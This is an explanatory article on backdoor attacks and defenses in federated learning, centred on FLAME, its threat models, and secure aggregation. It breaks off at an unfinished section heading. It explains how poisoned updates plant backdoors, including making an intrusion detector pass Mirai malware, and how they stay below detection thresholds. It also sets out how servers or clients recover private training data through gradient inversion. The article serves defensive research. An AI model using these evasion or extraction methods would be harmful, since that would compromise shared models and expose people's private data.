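# Backdoor attacks in federated learning: why a defense must protect both privacy and security against a generic adversary

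## What is federated learning, and what is a backdoor in it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without any of them handing the data over. These parties, called clients, may be phones, home routers, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only its update, the change that training made to the model, to a central server. The server, called the aggregator, combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because photos and typed messages are good training data that people do not want to upload.

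Google, Apple and Meta all run production federated learning systems, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the technique has scaled to millions of devices. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, depends on it. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes federated training on user data as still critical for launching the keyboard's small language models, even after pre-training on synthetic text. In medicine, *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) discusses hospitals and clinics that train a shared model without moving patient records. It also warns that a curious server may still learn something about the records from the updates it receives.

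A second weakness is that the aggregator has no access to the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client trained on or whether the client trained honestly.

### One round of training

The model is usually a neural network, a function whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the function's answers on the training examples. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps. The server selects some clients, the clients download the current global model, each client trains it on local data, the server collects and combines the results, and the server uses the combined result to update the global model. In a typical phone deployment, the server selects between 50 and 5,000 devices per round from a population of at least a million, and training takes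 500 to 10,000 rounds.

Let $G_{t-1}$ be the weights of the global model before round $t$, and $W_i$ the weights that client $i$ has after local training. With $n$ clients in the round, the simplest rule for combining them is a plain average:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i = G_{t-1} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(W_i - G_{t-1}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the same thing in terms of updates: take the old model and add the average of the changes.

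McMahan's original rule, Federated Averaging, weights each client in proportion to its number of training examples. If every client takes a single training step, the weighted average equals the step that one computer would take with all the data. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a defense against backdoors, instead uses equal weights, as does much earlier work on these attacks, because the aggregator cannot verify the size of a client's dataset. Suppose ten clients hold 100 examples each and one of them reports 9,100. That client gets 91% of the weight under Federated Averaging, but 10% under equal weights, whatever it reports. However, equal weights also mean that an honest client with a lot of data counts no more than one with very little, and they do not limit the size of the update a client can send.

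### When clients' data differ

Statisticians call data iid (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Clients would have iid data if someone pooled all the examples, shuffled them and dealt them out, giving each client a small random sample of the whole. All other data are non-iid, which is the normal case in federated learning. Avent and colleagues remark that the iid assumption almost never holds in practice, though it makes the mathematics far easier.

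Clients' data can fail to be iid in several ways. People's handwriting slants differently even when they write the same words. Kangaroos appear mostly in photos taken by Australians and zoo visitors. Parked cars have snow on them in January in some parts of the United States but not in others. Different people are likely to finish the same sentence differently. Some clients also have much more data than others.

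Experimenters often have to create these differences artificially. For its tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, FLAME sorted clients into ten groups, one per class, and varied the fraction of each client's images that came from its group's class. At 0%, images are assigned at random, and at 100%, a client has images of only one class, such as birds. This method varies the mix of labels but not the other ways clients' data can differ. FLAME's word-prediction data already differed between clients, because each client was a different Reddit user. Honest clients therefore send different updates, so a defender has poor evidence of malice if all it knows is that an update is different.

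### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behavior in a model. The model gives the answer the attacker wants on inputs the attacker has chosen and works normally on everything else. The property of the input that sets off the backdoor is called the trigger. A trigger can be something added to the input. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a street-sign detector that takes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed limit. A trigger can also occur naturally, so an ordinary user can set off the backdoor without anyone tampering with the input. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018; published in 2020) describes an early demonstration in which an image classifier labeled green cars as birds and a word predictor finished certain sentences with a word the attacker chose.

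FLAME's formal definition has two lines. Write $f(G, x)$ for the answer of model $G$ on input $x$, $G'$ for the poisoned model, $I_A$ for the trigger set (all the inputs the attacker has chosen) and $c'$ for the attacker's answer. Then

$$f(G', x) = \begin{cases} c' \neq f(G, x) & \text{for all } x \in I_A \\ f(G, x) & \text{for all } x \notin I_A \end{cases}$$

The top line describes the harm, and the bottom line describes how the attack stays hidden. Real attacks satisfy both only approximately. An aggregator could not use this definition as a test, because it does not know the trigger set and has no clean model $G$ to compare with the model the round produced.

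A backdoor differs from untargeted poisoning, where the attacker just wants the model to perform badly. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues consider untargeted poisoning easier to defend against, because an aggregator can test the models that clients submit and reject those that perform poorly. A backdoored model passes that check unless the test data contain the trigger. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since, as Avent and colleagues point out, a backdoor whose trigger is present in every test input amounts to an untargeted attack.

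*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, by four researchers who all later worked on FLAME (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020), describes a backdoor in an intrusion detector. The clients are security gateways, which are home routers that monitor traffic from cameras, smart plugs and similar devices. Together they train a model of normal traffic, and a gateway raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. The attacker wants the detector to ignore Mirai, well-known malware that infects such devices, so the trigger set consists of Mirai's traffic and the attacker's answer is "normal". Devices the attacker has already compromised emit a little of that traffic while the gateway is collecting training data, and the gateway records it as normal behavior. In a simulation with 100 gateways and the traffic of one type of device, compromised devices behind a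 fifth of the gateways were enough to make the shared model pass all of the malware traffic.

### Poisoning the data and poisoning the model

The gateways in that experiment ran the right software and reported the true result, but they trained on bad data. Researchers call this data poisoning. Another common form is label flipping, which *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes as training on examples with deliberately wrong labels. Model poisoning requires more access, because the attacker must control the client itself to change how it trains or alter the update before sending it.

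Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning because it, too, works by changing the update. A defense that could handle any malicious update would therefore handle both. They left open whether an attacker could produce every malicious update through bad data alone, but conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that, in a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, model poisoning needed 8 malicious clients to reach 50% success on the backdoor, while data poisoning needed 400. A single malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round, but the backdoor faded as honest clients kept training, and some backdoors faded much faster than others.

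Researchers disagree about how realistic this is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates the one-shot replacement of the global model as less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds, which requires no privileged access. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) calls model poisoning impractical when the clients are organizations such as banks and hospitals, because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run institution or persuade it to break a contract. That seems a fair point about likelihood, but an attack could still have serious consequences, because one bad client in a federation of a dozen hospitals has a large influence on the average. When the clients are phones, each has very little influence, but nobody can vouch for all of them.

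### An update as an arrow

Much of the work on defenses describes models geometrically. A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight (about 500,000 for the intrusion detector in FLAME's tests, 20 million for the word predictor). The old global model $G_{t-1}$ is one point, a client's trained model $W_i$ is another, and the update $U_i = W_i - G_{t-1}$ is the arrow from the first to the second.

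An arrow has a length, here the ordinary Euclidean length $\|U_i\|$, and a direction. To compare the directions of two updates, defenders often use the cosine distance:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{U_i \cdot U_j}{\|U_i\|\,\|U_j\|}$$

The cosine distance between two updates is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. With only two weights, the updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) have lengths 5 and 10 and a cosine distance of 0. The updates (3, 4) and (4, −3) have the same length and a cosine distance of 1. Stretching an update therefore changes its length but not its direction. The FLAME paper describes comparing updates but writes the formula with the complete local models $W_i$. This difference matters because stretching an update does change the angle between complete weight vectors.

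FLAME describes three kinds of poisoned update, which differ in direction and length. The first points in a different direction from the honest updates, usually because the attacker has trained hard on the backdoor, with a lot of poisoned data or many passes over it. The second points in roughly the same direction as the honest updates but is much longer, because the attacker has enlarged it to offset the dilution from averaging. The third is close to the honest updates in both direction and length, because the attacker has limited the training or shrunk the update, which also reduces its effect on the global model. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues conclude that no detector can be sure of finding every poisoned update, because the attacker controls both direction and length.

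### The basic measures

Experiments on backdoors report the same few quantities, though under a variety of names.

| Measure | Definition | Name in FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share | Malicious clients as a fraction of all participating clients | Poisoned model rate (PMR) |
| Poisoned data rate | Poisoned examples as a fraction of a malicious client's training data | Poisoned data rate (PDR) |
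| Attack success rate | Fraction of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer | Backdoor accuracy (BA) |
| Main-task accuracy | Fraction of ordinary inputs on which the model answers correctly | Main task accuracy (MA) |

The first two describe the attack, and the last two describe its outcome. A successful attacker achieves a high attack success rate and leaves main-task accuracy unchanged. A good defense lowers the attack success rate without changing main-task accuracy.

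The share of malicious clients in the whole population can differ a good deal from their share in a given round. If 8 of 80,000 clients are malicious and 100 are drawn at random per round, a malicious client is selected about once in a hundred rounds. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) review attacks that spread a backdoor over several clients, some by splitting the trigger. They argue that exposure is determined by the malicious updates that reach the aggregator, and that most studies report only the population figure.

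The definition of the poisoned data rate has changed. In the 2020 intrusion-detection paper, it is the ratio of malicious to benign data, whereas in FLAME it is the malicious fraction of all the data. A rate of 35% under the older definition is about 26% under the newer one.

Lian and colleagues measure the attack success rate only on inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's target class. Otherwise, a clean model's correct predictions for that class would count as successful attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran into this problem with a trigger meant to make the model classify any image as a bird. When an attack failed completely, the measured success rate was still 10%, because a tenth of the images were birds.

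Main-task accuracy is hard to interpret without an unattacked model's accuracy for comparison. FLAME's word predictor is right only 22.7% of the time with no attacker, so 22.3% under the defense is a good result. The 2020 intrusion-detection paper measures main-task accuracy only on normal traffic, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%.

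## Who are the attackers, and what makes the setting generic?

The malicious share and the attack success rate describe what malicious clients do, but they leave out the server, which may be studying honest clients' updates to learn about their data. In January 2021, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues published FLGUARD, a defense meant to address both dangers, which they later developed into FLAME. Their threat model, which describes the attackers' goals and abilities, has two adversaries.

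### The malicious clients

The first adversary wants to plant a backdoor in the global model without anyone noticing. It fully controls $k$ of the $n$ clients, with $k < n/2$, including their data and training, so it can use both data poisoning and model poisoning. It also knows everything the aggregator does, including which defense it runs, but cannot interfere with the aggregator's computation or control the honest clients.

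Nguyen and colleagues add a condition about distance to their definition of a backdoor, because a poisoned model also has to get past the aggregator. If $W$ is an honest client's model and $W'$ a poisoned one, the attacker wants

$$\mathrm{dist}(W, W') < \eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for the smallest difference that the aggregator's detector can pick up. The attacker does not need to see an honest client's model to aim for this. Training a model on clean data gives a good stand-in, and so does the last global model.

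The attacker may inject no backdoor, one backdoor or several in any round, and the aggregator does not know which. Some earlier defenses always sort the updates into two groups and throw out the smaller one, so they discard honest clients whenever nobody is attacking. The malicious clients can also divide up the work. In one scenario that Nguyen and colleagues describe, some inject a backdoor while others send random models to confuse the sorting.

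Other researchers give the attacker even more knowledge. *ProDiGy* (2025) still limits the attacker to fewer than half the clients, but lets the malicious clients see the honest clients' updates and plan a joint attack, though their aim is to disrupt training rather than plant a backdoor. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) introduces a "full-information adaptive adversary" as a new threat model for backdoors. Nguyen and colleagues do not list the honest updates among the things their attacker knows. An attacker who could see those updates would not have to estimate how far a poisoned update can safely differ from them.

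### The curious aggregator

The second adversary is the server. For each client $i$, it tries to learn as much as possible about the training data $D_i$ from the model $W_i$, such as whether the data included a particular record. The server sees every client's model and knows who sent it. A client sees only the global model, which combines everyone's contributions, so Nguyen and colleagues consider inference by the server much more powerful than inference by a client.

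This aggregator is honest-but-curious. It combines the updates exactly as the protocol prescribes and does its snooping on the side.

FLGUARD's abstract (Nguyen et al.) warns of a "malicious aggregator", but cryptographers normally use "malicious" for a party that may break the protocol, and the aggregator in FLGUARD's formal model never does. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang et al., 2022) points out that EIFFeL, another private defense, also calls a server malicious when it only tries to infer private information. The distinction matters for backdoors because a server willing to break the protocol could put a backdoor into the global model itself and send it to everyone, without the help of any malicious clients.

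### What "generic" means

FLAME calls an adversary generic when the defender makes no strong assumptions about the attack strategy or about how the honest and poisoned data are distributed. The defender cannot assume that malicious clients enlarge their updates, that they all use the same backdoor, or that honest clients have iid data. The term describes what the defender doesn't know, so a generic adversary can still be limited in what it can do.

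Nguyen and colleagues set three requirements for a defense in this setting.

To be effective, a defense must keep the backdoor behavior out of the new global model. It may let some poisoned updates through if they end up having no effect. On CIFAR-10, about 14% of the models that FLGUARD's filter accepted were poisoned, but the attack success rate was 0% after the defense's remaining steps. A detector that catches nearly all the poisoned updates still fails if the few it misses are enough to plant the backdoor.

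A defense must preserve the model's performance on its main task. Without this requirement, defending would be easy, because a defense could remove the backdoor by making the model useless. When Nguyen and colleagues clipped updates to a small fixed length, both the attack success rate and main-task accuracy fell to 0%.

The defense must work without prior knowledge of the attack and without assuming a particular data distribution, such as iid data. This excludes Krum and Auror, two earlier defenses that assume honest clients' data are iid, and FoolsGold, which assumes they are not. The defense also can't be tuned by trial and error on poisoned examples, because the aggregator has none.

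The third requirement is much harder to check than the other two. One experiment can show whether a defense removed a given backdoor and how that affected accuracy, but no number of experiments can cover every strategy and every distribution. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLGUARD on 108 different backdoors across image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection, but they chose all of them. FLAME also argues mathematically that enough random noise removes backdoors. It proves part of this argument only for linear models, which are far simpler than neural networks, and relies on experiments for the rest.

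Privacy is not among the three requirements. *ProtegoFed* (2026), a backdoor defense for the federated fine-tuning of language models, does include it, along with preventing backdoors, keeping the model useful and limiting overhead. However, its privacy requirement is only that clients do not share their original data, which is true of federated learning in general. Hiding the updates from a curious server is a much stronger requirement. *ProtegoFed* does not consider such a server, since it assumes that the clients and server are all benign and that the poison is already mixed into the clients' data.

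### From FLGUARD to FLAME

Nguyen and colleagues first presented FLGUARD as the answer to a conflict between security and privacy. An aggregator has to examine clients' updates to find backdoors, but it must not see them if the clients' data is to stay private. In the conclusion, they call FLGUARD the first defense that "protects both privacy and security in a generic adversarial setting".

The emphasis began to change within the same month. The second version's abstract opens with multi-backdoor attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues say no existing defense could stop these without badly damaging the model. The abstract doesn't mention inference attacks until halfway through.

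By the time Nguyen and colleagues published FLAME at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022, backdoors had become its main subject. The full title is *FLAME: Taming Backdoors in Federated Learning*, and the abstract does not mention inference attacks. The introduction lists four contributions, all about backdoors, and then discusses protection from a curious aggregator as an "orthogonal aspect". The private version of the defense has its own section after the main experiments.

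Researchers have good reason to treat privacy as a separate matter. A backdoor defense is a rule for turning a set of updates into a new global model, and secure computation is a way to carry out a rule without seeing the inputs. Researchers can study the rule without thinking about cryptography, an organization that trusts its server can use the rule alone, and someone else can improve the cryptography later. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (Yordanov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, improves the cryptography for an existing defense, FLAME. It keeps FLAME's three steps of filtering, clipping and adding noise, and runs them with cryptography that remains secure even if the computing parties break the protocol.

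A designer cannot choose the privacy and security protections independently and then combine them. The standard privacy tool, secure aggregation, shows the server only the sum of the updates, and *CQSA* (2026) repeats the warning that this limits the server's ability to detect malicious clients. Even with more flexible cryptography, the defense rule itself had to change. Nguyen and colleagues replaced FLAME's clustering algorithm with a simpler one in the private version because one step of the original required too much computation to run securely. Yordanov made the same replacement and also swapped the usual Gaussian noise for a bounded approximation that works with whole numbers.

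Because of such changes, evidence about the ordinary version may not apply to the private one. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two clustering algorithms and found very similar results, so the substitution seems to have done little harm in this case. "Orthogonal" is still too strong, since a designer who thinks only about backdoors may well choose a rule that is impractical to run privately.

### What the generic setting still assumes

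A defense can satisfy FLAME's definition of generic and still depend on three assumptions about who is honest.

First, honest clients must be in the majority. FLAME treats the majority as normal. It keeps a group of similar updates that contains more than half the clients, and it uses the median length of all the updates as its clipping bound. If the attacker controls most of the clients, the group FLAME keeps may be the attacker's. Wang and colleagues warn that the accuracy of FLAME's global model could fall to the level of random guessing once half or more of the clients are malicious.

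This majority has to hold among the clients in each round, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority in the whole population. Suppose the server picks clients at random from a very large population that is 30% malicious, a share that may be far beyond what real attackers could reach. With 10 clients per round, at least half are malicious in about 15% of rounds, compared with only about one in 45,000 rounds with 100 clients. Small rounds are therefore risky even when most clients are honest, especially since Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a single round.

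Second, the aggregator must compute correctly. FLAME's protection against backdoors consists entirely of steps the aggregator applies to the updates, and a client who receives the new global model cannot check that the aggregator applied them.

The private version adds a third assumption, that two servers do not collude. Each client splits its model into two parts that add up to the original and sends one to each server. Neither part reveals the model by itself, but the servers could recover every client's model by adding its two parts together. Cryptography cannot prevent this, so the protection depends on who runs the servers. The assumption is more plausible for two competing companies than for two departments of the same company.

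Both servers must also follow the protocol. Yordanov considers this inadequate and calls security against malicious parties "imperative".

### Threat models that place trust elsewhere

Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, drop the assumption of a correct aggregator. Their server may return a tampered global model, and the clients have to be able to notice. The check relies on a simple fact about sums. For any vector $V$ and client models $g_1, \dots, g_N$,

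$$V \cdot \sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n = \sum_{n=1}^{N} V \cdot g_n$$

The server first commits to its result by sending it to the clients, who can calculate the global model from it. The clients then hash the result into a short digital fingerprint and use that to generate a random vector $V$. Each client multiplies $V$ by its own model and shares the resulting number with the others through the server. Every client then multiplies $V$ by the global model and checks that the answer equals the total of the shared numbers. A cheating server cannot tailor a false result to $V$, because changing the result changes $V$.

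However, Liao and colleagues assume that no client helps the server by uploading false information, because earlier work had shown that verification is infeasible in that case. A correctly computed sum of backdoored updates also passes verification. EIFL thus protects against a dishonest server but not against malicious clients, whereas FLAME does the reverse.

MUDGUARD, by Wang and colleagues, allows for much more dishonesty. Most of the clients and a minority of the servers may be malicious, and they may work together. There must be at least three servers. To cope with a malicious majority of clients, MUDGUARD sorts the updates into groups, combines each group separately and sends each client only its own group's model. It therefore doesn't need to decide which group is honest. If the sorting works, the attackers' updates affect only the models that the attackers themselves receive.

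This gives up the single shared model, and honest clients in different groups no longer learn from each other. It also creates a new privacy problem. If an honest client is grouped only with attackers, the attackers can subtract their own updates from the group's result and recover the client's update. Wang and colleagues add random noise to the results to make this harder. In their tests on small images, targeted attacks had a success rate between 0% and 5%.

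Another approach is to trust the server completely and give it some clean data. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) requires only an honest server and one honest client, and the server does not have to know how many clients are malicious. The server might have had the data before the federation began, or a trusted client might temporarily take over the server's role. The paper's experiments use label flipping, sign flipping and random noise, so they provide little evidence about well-hidden backdoors.

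Wang and colleagues object that a reference dataset violates the basic premise of federated learning, that clients keep their data to themselves. That seems too sweeping, since a server could use public data or pay volunteers. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which deals with banks and hospitals, more cautiously calls a clean dataset at the server "not always realistic" in regulated settings. A bigger difficulty for a generic defense is that the reference data must resemble the clients' data. According to Wang and colleagues, two earlier defenses, FLTrust and Zeno++, require reference data from the same distribution as the clients' data, but a generic defense is supposed to work without knowing that distribution.

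| Threat model | Malicious clients | Server | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, private FLAME | Fewer than half | Two servers, curious but following the protocol | No collusion between the servers |
| Liao and colleagues | None; clients are only curious | May tamper with the result | Clients that send correct information |
| Wang and colleagues | May be the majority | A minority of at least three servers may be malicious | Separate models for separate groups |
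| Kritharakis and colleagues | All but one | Fully trusted | Trustworthy data at the server |

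## Why do privacy protection and backdoor defense get in each other's way?

A single server that compares updates to find backdoors could also use them to learn about the clients' data, because each update is computed from that data. Private FLAME and MUDGUARD therefore both divide the server's work among several servers.

### What an update reveals

A client trains by computing a gradient, a list of numbers that describe how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After a single step, the update is the gradient multiplied by a number that the server usually knows, so a server that has the update can calculate the gradient.

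A gradient can contain training data almost literally. A neuron in the first layer of a network multiplies each input number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. The gradient for each weight is an error signal times the matching input number, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. Dividing one by the other therefore gives the input:

$$x = \frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b}$$

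Here $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the input is (3, 5) and the error signal is 2, the weight gradients are (6, 10), the bias gradient is 2, and the division gives (3, 5). If the client also trains on (1, 1) with the same error signal, the weight gradients add up to (8, 12) and the bias gradients to 4, so the division gives (2, 3), which is neither input. Mixing examples is a natural protection, which many attacks are designed to undo.

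An attacker may only want to know whether a particular record was in the training data, rather than obtain a full copy of the data. This attack is called membership inference. If the client is a cancer clinic, the answer may reveal that someone was a patient there. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) describes one clue that a record was used in training, which is that the model changes only slightly when it trains on a record it has already learned.

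A server that sees each update separately can compare clients to learn about their data. *United We Defend* (2026) describes an attack called FedMIA, which uses the other clients' updates to estimate how a model behaves on a record it was not trained on. It then tests whether the target client's model behaves differently on that record, and combines the evidence over many rounds. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) defines source inference as identifying the client that a piece of data came from. Separate updates make this possible too, whereas a sum of updates doesn't show which client contributed what.

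In property inference, the attacker looks for a general fact about a client's data, which may be unrelated to the model's task. For example, a server might try to infer whether the photos a client used to train a smile detector mostly show children. It can train some copies of the global model on photos with children and others on photos without, train a classifier to distinguish the resulting updates, and apply that classifier to the client's update.

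A server can also estimate label proportions, meaning how much of a client's data belongs to each class. An image classifier usually has one bias per class in its last layer. With the standard loss function and a single training step, the gradient for the bias of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c} = \bar{p}_c - q_c$$

where $\bar{p}_c$ is the average probability the model gives to class $c$ and $q_c$ is the fraction of the client's examples in that class. An untrained model with ten classes gives each about 10%. If the gradient for "bird" is −0.3, then 40% of the client's images are birds. When the classes are diagnoses, the same calculation gives the share of a hospital's patients with each disease. It becomes less exact when the client takes several steps, because the model's predictions change along the way.

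The most ambitious attack is gradient inversion, which tries to reconstruct the training examples themselves. The attacker starts with a random guess, computes the gradient that the guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess to bring its gradient closer to the real one:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; d\big(g(x),\, g^*\big)$$

Here $g^*$ is the client's gradient, $g(x)$ is the gradient for guess $x$, and $d$ is a distance measure, often cosine distance. The attacker may repeat the adjustment tens of thousands of times.

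### How well the attacks work

For photographs, the privacy risk from a server that follows the protocol seems smaller than early demonstrations suggested. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested gradient inversion on four image collections. Reconstructions got worse with larger batches (the groups of examples a client processes together), higher resolution, more complex networks and better-trained models. A single image was harder to recover from the image classifier ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from the smaller ResNet-18. The attack also got harder when clients trained for several local steps before sending an update, as they normally do.

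Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave the attacker nearly every advantage. The client trained on one image for one step, and the server knew the label. Of five modern classifiers at ordinary resolution, only Swin-T leaked an image with recognizable structure. When the client trained on two images, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise. Three object detectors leaked nothing useful under normal training.

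These results depend on details that nobody chose for privacy reasons. Valadi and colleagues could reconstruct images from one version of ResNet-18 but not from another of the same size that differs only in the order of operations inside each block. Swin-T and its successor both leaked clearly after the researchers adapted them to tiny images. The study also used only one target image per setting and excluded attackers who already have a good model of what the client's images look like. Valadi and colleagues warn that their conclusions don't cover common medical-imaging systems, which often use small networks and low resolution. The reassuring evidence is therefore weakest in one of the fields where privacy matters most. Five of the paper's seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software.

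Overestimating the danger also does harm. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the models they exchanged might expose sensitive information through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues cite the case as a reason to measure the risk more carefully, though their own experiments used images, while the healthcare providers had tables of patient data.

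The attack in *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recovers exact records from large batches of tabular data. An attacker usually cannot tell by looking whether a reconstructed row of numbers is right, so the attack includes a mathematical test that certifies when it has isolated a single record. However, the server has to alter the model it sends out, which an honest-but-curious aggregator would not do, and clients have to train on it without checking. Guo and colleagues found that attacks of this type work well but are easy for clients to detect.

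Text is more exposed, even to a server that follows the protocol. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and in many models only the rows for tokens in the client's text receive a nonzero gradient. The server can therefore see which tokens the client used, and then has to work out their order. Feng, Chegne and colleagues recovered up to 92.9% of the private text in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025, first presented in 2024). Their attack still worked when clients froze those rows and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

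More recently, *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) attacked batches of up to 16 text sequences on a type of model often used for search and classification. The attack scored 60% on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the reconstruction shares with the original. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so this score doesn't mean that the server could read 60% of the sentences, but the recovered words could still give away a name or a diagnosis.

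Membership inference results are harder to compare because they can depend on how experimenters split the data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a third party's genomics benchmark to reduce this problem. Poor image reconstructions are no evidence that membership or label proportions are safe, because the server needs to extract far less information to infer them.

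### Secure aggregation step by step

Secure aggregation is the usual way to keep individual updates from the server. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes the original practical protocol, SecAgg, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017. SecAgg hides each update by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel when the server sums the updates.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the updates 3, 5 and 4. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret key that the server does not know and uses it to generate a mask. The mask is 7 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 4 for B and C. In each pair, one client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

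| Client | Update | Mask shared with A | Mask shared with B | Mask shared with C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | | +7 | +2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | −7 | | +4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | −2 | −4 | | −2 |
| Total | 12 | | | | 12 |

The server receives 12, 2 and −2 and learns only their sum, 12. For $n$ clients with updates $x_i$ and a mask $m_{ij}$ for each pair $i<j$, client $i$ sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ji}$$

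Every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total of the $y_i$ equals the total of the $x_i$.

In a real update, each weight has its own mask, and clients generate these masks from a short shared seed. Clients also round their updates to whole numbers and calculate modulo a large prime, so numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Every masked value is then equally likely whatever the update was, so a large masked value is no evidence of a large update.

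Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If C drops out after A and B have sent their numbers, the server has 12 + 2 = 14, although A and B together hold only 8. The extra 6 comes from the masks they shared with C. Clients therefore give each other pieces of their secrets at the start, so that those who remain can help the server reconstruct the missing masks. Both the setup and the recovery take a lot of work because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. A thousand clients form 499,500 pairs. Later protocols reduce this work by pairing each client with only a few others or, as in DISAGG, by having a small committee of clients do the adding.

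The guarantee fails if enough clients collude with the server. If A and B reveal their updates, 3 and 5, the server can subtract them from the total of 12 and find that C holds 4. Mehmood and colleagues therefore promise only that the server and a limited number of colluding clients learn nothing about the honest clients beyond the sum of their updates. Guo and colleagues also describe LOKI, another attack that breaks the protocol. The server sends each client a differently altered model so that it can separate their contributions even under secure aggregation.

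The sum can leak training data too. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that needs only the average update and that any participating client could run. The client subtracts its own contribution from the average, generates candidate sentences, and checks whether each one's gradient is present in the remainder. It then subtracts the gradients of the sentences it has confirmed, which makes the others easier to find. On a small language model, with four other clients training on 32 short movie-review sentences each, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly, 51 of them in the first pass.

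Nguyen and colleagues considered inference by clients much weaker than inference by the server, and this result narrows the gap. Averaging over more data still greatly reduces recovery. With 512 sentences, recovery fell to a little over 40%, and it made almost no difference whether the extra sentences came from more clients or larger batches. With enough text, recovery approached zero. The full attack also works on only one family of language models, and random noise stopped it at every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tested. Secure aggregation is thus useful mainly when it combines many clients.

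### Two rounds with the same sum

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that a backdoor defense relies on. Suppose four clients send updates of 2, 2, 2 and 2 in one round, and 1, 1, 1 and 5 in another. The last client in the second round is an outlier and may be malicious, but the updates add up to 8 in both rounds. If the server sees only the sum, any calculation it performs gives the same answer for both rounds, so no detector can tell them apart.

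A defense that sees the individual updates would treat the two rounds differently. If it clips every update to the median length, as FLAME does, it changes nothing in the first round, and the average stays at 2. In the second round the median is 1, so it cuts the 5 down to 1, and the average becomes 1. The sum is the same in both rounds but the correct results differ, so the server can't compute FLAME's clipping from the sum. Nor can it use the sum to filter out the client that sent the 5. The same problem applies to real updates with millions of numbers, since infinitely many sets of updates add up to any given total.

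Under plain averaging, both rounds also produce the same global model, so the server cannot tell from that model what the fourth client contributed.

Giving the server the individual updates solves this problem but brings back the inference attacks. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) calls privacy and security "contradictory in nature". That is true of a single server that reads whatever it receives, but secure computation can reduce the conflict.

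The equal-sums argument shows only that some attacks are undetectable, and a server that sees only sums can still detect others. It can test the new global model on public data and discard the round if accuracy falls, which catches crude sabotage but not a well-hidden backdoor. It can also reject a sum that is far larger than those of earlier rounds, as it would be if one client sent an update of 5,000 when the others sent 2.

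Shrinking the sum or adding noise to it limits how much the model can change in one round. But this weakens honest contributions along with malicious ones, so a patient attacker loses little. FLAME adds noise after averaging, so that step could in principle work on a sum, but it sets the amount of noise from the median length of the individual updates, which the server can't compute from the sum. The server could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client would refuse unless it had to prove that it had complied.

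### Summing within small groups

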